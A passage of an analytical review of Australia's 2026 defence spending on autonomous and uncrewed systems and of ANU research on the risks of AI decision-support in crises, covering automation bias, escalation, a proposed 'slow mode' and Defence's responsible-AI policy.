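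Defence does not seem to have answered these criticisms directly. It usually cites the number and value of ASCA's contracts as evidence of progress, but it could have cited similar figures for the Hub, which had more contracts. A list of ASCA products that ADF units now use would be a better answer to the 2023 article.

### The 2026 spending plan

Four months after Davis's report, the government published its new strategy and spending plan. Marles announced A$12–15 billion for autonomous systems over the decade, which he said was A$2–5 billion more than in the 2024 plan. Grattan gives the split as up to A$8.1 billion for air, A$4.5 billion for maritime and A$2.4 billion for land systems. About A$7 billion more goes to counter-drone defences, bringing the total to A$22 billion.

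Smaller uncrewed systems get A$2.2–3.1 billion of the A$12–15 billion, or about a fifth. That is at most A$310 million a year across three services. Nuclear-powered submarines and their infrastructure will take A$71–96 billion, about six times as much as all the autonomous systems. The government has therefore accepted a high–low mix in principle, but most of the money still goes to the high end. Davis's report sets no target, so readers cannot judge from it whether a fifth is enough.

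The plan matches only some of the other recommendations. Counter-drone funding more than doubled, and some of it will go to lasers, as Davis wanted. Pillar 2 still covers six fields instead of the three Davis recommended. Even where the plan matches the advice, ASPI can't claim much credit, because Marles attributed the funding increase to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, which Davis was also watching.

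In Hughes, Stewart and colleagues' *NDS 2026* (2026), a collection of ASPI reactions, Davis called the investment in Ghost Bat and Ghost Shark "a good move", welcomed the urgency about counter-drone equipment, and asked when the ground-based interceptors for missile defence would arrive. The brief comment didn't mention the low end of the mix, which had been the main demand in December.

Davis counted A$16.4–21.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2024 plan, whereas Marles's figures imply about A$10 billion. The 2026 plan therefore looks like a cut from Davis's figure but an increase from Marles's. Neither of them listed the items in the total, but the most likely explanation is that Davis counted more kinds of equipment. He added up figures from three parts of the plan, and Defence's headings often mix uncrewed systems with other things, as in the 2026 plan's "Undersea warfare and uncrewed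 maritime systems". Adding up whole headings of that kind would include sensors and other equipment that the government leaves out. The increase is best measured against the government's own baseline, though nobody can verify the increase until Defence publishes the items in that baseline.

Davis also reported that the government had approved only A$640 million of the 2024 total, or 3 to 4 percent. That figure was out of date by December 2025 because the government had already signed an A$1.7 billion contract for Ghost Sharks, which Davis's report also mentions.

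### Promised money and appropriated money

*The cost of defence* (2026), ASPI's annual budget study, compares the 2026–27 budget with the strategy published a month earlier to assess how much of the plan the government has funded. Ablong, Hughes and Cohen (2026), who co-wrote the study, report in *Capability* that the budget appropriates about four cents of every dollar in the extra A$53 billion the government announced for the decade. The rest depends on later budgets and on private financing that the government has yet to arrange.

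Four cents in the dollar is less alarming than it sounds, because spending the money evenly over ten years would provide only ten cents a year. The government plans to spend A$14 billion of the A$53 billion, or 26 cents in the dollar, within four years. Most of the spending comes later, when future governments could cut it. Ablong and colleagues cite the 2009 Defence White Paper, after which governments abandoned about A$48 billion of promised funding.

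Spending on new equipment falls by A$724 million in 2026–27, while workforce spending rises by A$815 million. The fall is partly due to the exchange rate. Defence Connect's *Cash?* (2026) reports that a stronger Australian dollar took A$884 million off Defence's budget for the year by making American equipment cheaper, without changing what the ADF will receive. That adjustment is larger than the fall in equipment spending, but it also covers other costs.

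ASPI's finding about approvals matters more for autonomous systems. Across the main investment priorities, 75 to 80 percent of planned spending typically still needs government approval. For air and missile defence, which Davis's drone wall relies on to protect northern bases, the government has approved A$850 million of A$21–30 billion. According to Defence Connect, the approved share of the whole program has stayed at 30 to 33 percent through successive plans, even as the plans grew. ASPI suggests this may be the most Defence and the government can process in a year. If so, a larger drone budget won't deliver drones any sooner, and ASCA's prototypes will also have to wait for approval.

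One of ASPI's key findings is that the workforce is now the "binding constraint" on the ADF. This is relevant to both ASCA and uncrewed systems, although Ablong and colleagues mention neither in their summary. The finding strengthens Davis's case to the extent that uncrewed systems need fewer people. These systems still need operators, maintainers and engineers, and Ablong and colleagues include engineers among the specialists in short supply.

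The government does not appear to have replied to the study. The Cobram Courier's *Defence trade off as 53b spending spree backloaded* (2026) set the study against Marles's statement in April, before it was published, that Australia was making its biggest peacetime increase in defence spending. Paterson (2026), from the opposition, quoted the study in *Finance and ASPI expose Marles's defence funding spin* and added that, according to Finance officials, Defence would bear the loss if private financing and land sales raised less than expected.

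ASPI itself is less critical than the opposition. The Strategist's *2026 cost of Defence continues a tradition of defence-spending scrutiny* (2026) calls the budget a "partial success" and the program "broadly correctly sized, if late to deliver". *Strategy meets reality* (2026), a collection of articles from ASPI's defence conference, was published on 17 November and also focuses on delivery. One of its four parts discusses Davis's theme of how to divide money between sophisticated platforms and newer technology that Defence could field quickly.

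To address slow delivery, the government is creating a Defence Delivery Agency, which will merge three acquisition groups and open in July 2027. ASPI regards it as the main chance to raise the rate of approvals.

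## Expert studies of AI in crises: the work at ANU

Most of the ASPI authors want the ADF to get AI and autonomous systems sooner. Researchers at ANU have studied what could go wrong in an international crisis once officers and ministers depend on AI. The main works are an April 2026 policy brief by Aina Turillazzi, a doctoral researcher at SDSC, and the Defence-funded project on AI and the decision to go to war that Toni Erskine led.

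Only the brief comes from SDSC. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group concerned mainly with nuclear risks, published it. SDSC seems to have done little other recent work on autonomy or defence innovation.

### How faster analysis could escalate a crisis

Turillazzi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, argues that much of the ADF's AI is going into systems that turn sensor data into advice. One is the Integrated Undersea Surveillance System, a submarine-detection network with a budget of up to A$8.3 billion. Many such systems include decision-support software, which analyses data and advises the person making the decision.

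She accepts that this software can calm a crisis. Better tracking makes a navy less likely to mistake a harmless ship for a hostile one. More reliable supplies give commanders less reason to act before an enemy can cut those supplies off.

Turillazzi's first worry is that earlier warnings will put leaders under pressure to respond sooner, perhaps by raising the readiness of their forces, before they know what the other side intends. In a crisis over Taiwan, signs of missile activity could set off alerts across allied networks while information was still incomplete. An earlier warning can also give leaders more time to think, so her argument depends on whether they use that time to check the evidence or to act faster. She expects military routines to reward speed.

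Another danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output more than it deserves. An officer may simply confirm a recommendation instead of weighing the evidence. Fragmented data makes this worse, because units working from different data get inconsistent outputs that are hard to verify. Turillazzi contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. However, we can't tell from one famous case how often people override warnings that are correct.

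Rivals may also assume the worst. A Chinese naval commander who noticed Australian undersea surveillance during a crisis couldn't easily tell whether the surveillance was aimed at ordinary warships or at the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles. China relies on those submarines to retaliate against a nuclear attack, so a commander who thought they were in danger might escalate to protect them.

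### Four proposals

Turillazzi doesn't want to slow the adoption of AI. She makes four proposals for keeping it under control:

1. Decision-support software should have a "slow mode" for crises, which would demand stronger evidence and make uncertainty visible. It should also record which model version and assumptions produced each important output, and Defence should regularly have people try to find its weaknesses.
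2. Defence should deploy riskier AI only after its data meets set standards. The OneDefence Data Program, which is bringing Defence's scattered data into one system, would provide the test.
3. Australia should publish short principles on how it uses AI in intelligence and decision support, including what it will not automate.
4. Defence should buy and update software faster. ASCA should favour projects that work with OneDefence, have a plan for updates and cyber security, and go to operational units with dedicated staff to integrate them. Defence also needs to keep enough technical experts to check the software.

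The data test would make outputs more consistent, but not necessarily correct. If every unit draws on the same database, an error in it reaches all of them, and no unit gets a different answer that might reveal the mistake. OneDefence also covers only Australian data. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, Gerald Mako points out that the AUKUS partners share sensor data unevenly, so their systems may behave differently in the same conditions. In May 2026 the partners chose AI-enabled equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles as their first signature project under Pillar 2, with deliveries expected from 2027.

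Publishing limits on automation would be easy, but it may not address the fear that Turillazzi describes. In a June follow-up in The Strategist, *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), she suggests promising never to give AI final authority, similar to American and Chinese statements that humans will make the final decisions about nuclear weapons. The Chinese commander in her example is worried about what Australia's sensors can find. A promise that a human will decide what to do with the information doesn't make the submarines any safer, and China could not verify it.

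ASPI's Malcolm Davis wants ASCA to take more risks on immature technology, whereas Turillazzi wants it to be more selective about what it supports, partly because she thinks late delivery tempts forces to rely on prototypes too soon. Her data test is in some tension with her wish for Defence to buy software faster, because the test will hold up that software if OneDefence runs late.

### An invented crisis, with and without slow mode

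This example and its numbers are invented. During a standoff near Taiwan, an underwater microphone north of Darwin picks up a faint sound, and decision-support software must classify it. Of every 1,000 such sounds, 20 come from submarines and the rest from fishing boats, whales and other sources. The software flags 90 percent of the submarine sounds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

Without slow mode, the screen shows a probable submarine and a recommendation to send armed aircraft. The duty officer has a few minutes to decide, knows that the software catches nine submarines out of ten, and approves. The sound came from a trawler, but the rival sees the aircraft and puts its forces on alert. The software flags 18 of the 20 submarines but also 49 of the 980 other sounds, so only 18 of its 67 alerts, or 27 percent, are real.

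In slow mode, the software recommends only a further search until a second sensor confirms the alert. It shows that the alert comes from a single microphone and a fishing boat is a likely explanation. The officer sends an unarmed aircraft, which finds the trawler. If the second sensor is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, about 16 submarines and two or three other sounds will pass both tests, so about 87 percent of those alerts will be real.

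Slow mode also makes the ADF miss about four submarines in 20 instead of two, and react later to the others. A submarine moving at 15 knots covers about 14 kilometres in half an hour. In a real crisis, more of the sounds might come from submarines, and then slow mode would prevent fewer false alarms and miss more real threats.

Turillazzi doesn't say who would switch slow mode on or how much evidence it would require, and its value depends largely on those choices. It couldn't apply to a ship's gun that has only seconds to stop a missile. Her Strategist article adds that the software should stop at set points for a human to review its advice. It cites the American rule that senior officials must review autonomous weapons, but this is a weak precedent because those reviews happen before a weapon enters development and service, when nobody is waiting for a decision.

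### The ANU project on going to war

The ANU project studied the role of AI in deciding whether a state should use force at all, a decision that has its own body of international law. It covered automated self-defence, in which a machine would respond to an attack by itself, and software that advises leaders who are considering war. Most debate about military AI concerns a later stage, when war has begun and the question is whom or what autonomous weapons should attack.

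Erskine ran workshops at ANU in June 2023 and July 2024 with Steven Miller of Harvard. Participants discussed their draft recommendations with nine senior officials, five of them from Defence, at a one-day roundtable in July 2024. Erskine's August 2025 policy report for the project, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, lists 22 researchers from fields including law, computer science, philosophy and psychology. Only four of them were at ANU.

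The report contains 19 short briefs, grouped under four "complications" that AI could bring to decisions about war. Each brief gives its authors' recommendations, and the report doesn't rank them.

The first complication is that machines may displace human judgement, which could upset deterrence and escalate a conflict by accident. Benjamin Zala recommends that governments limit what they use AI-assisted warnings for, and that they assess the risks of AI in early-warning intelligence even if they have no nuclear weapons themselves. This is probably the most useful recommendation on this point for Australia, because it hosts a ground station for American missile-warning satellites at Pine Gap. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, adds that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, so states should hesitate to use systems that are no more accurate than people.

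Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are less pessimistic than others in this group. They think AI could help leaders recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear, and they support this with thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviet Union.

The second complication is automation bias. Erskine fears that leaders will behave as if software could take responsibility for a war, and will treat its estimate of whether the war is permissible as a definite answer. She recommends teaching leaders that the outputs are guesses based on data, and designing the software to remind them of this. The sociologist Jenny Davis would go further and prohibit automated decisions to use force. Davis also wants senior officers and intelligence specialists at the centre of the process, because technicians alone lack the expertise to judge the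 advice.

The third is opacity. If nobody can explain the advice behind a war, the public and other countries can't properly judge whether the war was legitimate. Sarah Logan of ANU recommends common rules for buying and overseeing generative AI across Australia's intelligence agencies. The agencies can't easily inspect the data that companies use to train language models, and much of that data is in English, which makes it a poor basis for understanding an adversary that uses another language.

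The fourth complication concerns organisations. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body with experts in law, ethics, technology and military affairs to advise decision-makers. Erskine and Jenny Davis warn that a government that trusts its software may allow less time to check the results, which would build automation bias into official procedure. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, is more hopeful and expects AI to help armed forces learn faster.

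Another contributor, Osonde Osoba, supports rules for responsible AI but describes a hypothetical case in which slow procedures weaken deterrence by delaying a state's response. His case is also a good objection to slow mode. A rival might attack because it expects Australia to hesitate, or attack early because it fears a very fast response. The studies don't establish which danger is greater.

ANU also submitted a shorter version of the report to the United Nations, whose Secretary-General was collecting views on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239. In that version, Erskine words the fourth complication more negatively, as AI "exacerbating organisational decision-making pathologies". The Australian version includes the possibility that AI might improve decisions as well as damage them, which better reflects what Ryan and others wrote.

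### Plausible mechanisms, unknown frequencies

Most of the briefs in the ANU report rely on theory, law or history. The main exception is Paul Lushenko's survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, was highly precise and had human oversight. The survey measured what American officers say they would trust, and Australian officers might behave quite differently under pressure.

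Turillazzi relies on public documents and other people's research. She writes that the risks of over-reliance in Australia "are not hypothetical", but her evidence is what Defence plans to build, such as Intelligent Automated Decision Superiority, an initiative to filter and rank intelligence automatically. These plans are a good reason to think the ADF will be exposed to automation bias, but they don't show that it has suffered from it. Neither the brief nor the ANU report estimates how often Australian operators accept bad advice.

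Defence could test how often operators follow wrong advice, with and without slow mode, by deliberately giving them some in exercises. Related experiments already exist in Australia. The Army's research centre has published *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, which studies AI that interprets images.

However, exercises can't reproduce the decision to start a war, and real cases are too rare for useful statistics, so governments will have to rely partly on expert judgement. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command has already used Anthropic's model Claude in a military campaign, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. But that war was already under way, so we can learn little from it about how leaders would use AI when deciding whether to start one.

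### Defence's March 2026 policy

Defence released its own rules for AI shortly before Turillazzi's brief came out, but neither the brief nor her June article discusses them. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), dated the year before its release, requires Defence to use AI lawfully, follow five principles including reliability and explainability, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. An "Accountable Officer" must answer for each AI system at every stage of its life and document any handover to a successor.

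The policy covers advisory software as well as weapons, so it can be compared directly with the ANU proposals.

| Proposal | Defence's policy |
|---|---|
| Slow mode for crises | No specific crisis setting |
| Records that allow audits | The link between inputs and outputs must be traceable |
| Data-readiness test | Requires testing, but sets no data standard |
| Published limits on automation | Names no decision that Defence will never automate |
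| Faster software buying | Not covered |
| Humans remain responsible | Nobody can transfer accountability to a technology |
| Independent safety regulator | Relies on Defence's AI centre and existing outside oversight |

The policy also shows a legal mistake in Turillazzi's work. She cites Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol as requiring informed human judgement in targeting. The Australian Department of Defence correctly describes it as a duty to review new weapons. Commanders' duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions come from other parts of the protocol. Article 36 therefore doesn't settle her concern about human judgement, though the concern is still reasonable.

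Defence agrees most clearly with the ANU authors about responsibility. But naming an accountable officer doesn't give that officer time to think. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a hypothetical commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended with 94 percent confidence. It argues that Australia has published no standard for how the commander should decide. It suggests that a second officer approve riskier strikes, and that the operator first read out the model's name, confidence and data source. Units could try both measures without waiting for new software, and the measures would partly do what a slow mode is meant to do.

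The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) credits Defence with committing to legal reviews of AI in weapons, which few countries do, but finds little detail on testing, monitoring or reporting. Britain, by comparison, has appointed responsible-AI officers across its defence ministry. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* raises the opposite concern, questioning how traceability and accountability duties would work in practice for electronic warfare. The stricter record-keeping Turillazzi wants could make those duties harder to apply.

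The bigger limitation for Erskine's subject is whom the policy covers. It applies to the department, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency, but the prime minister and cabinet decide whether to go to war. Defence's rules can improve the advice ministers receive, but don't require them to understand how AI shaped it or to question it.
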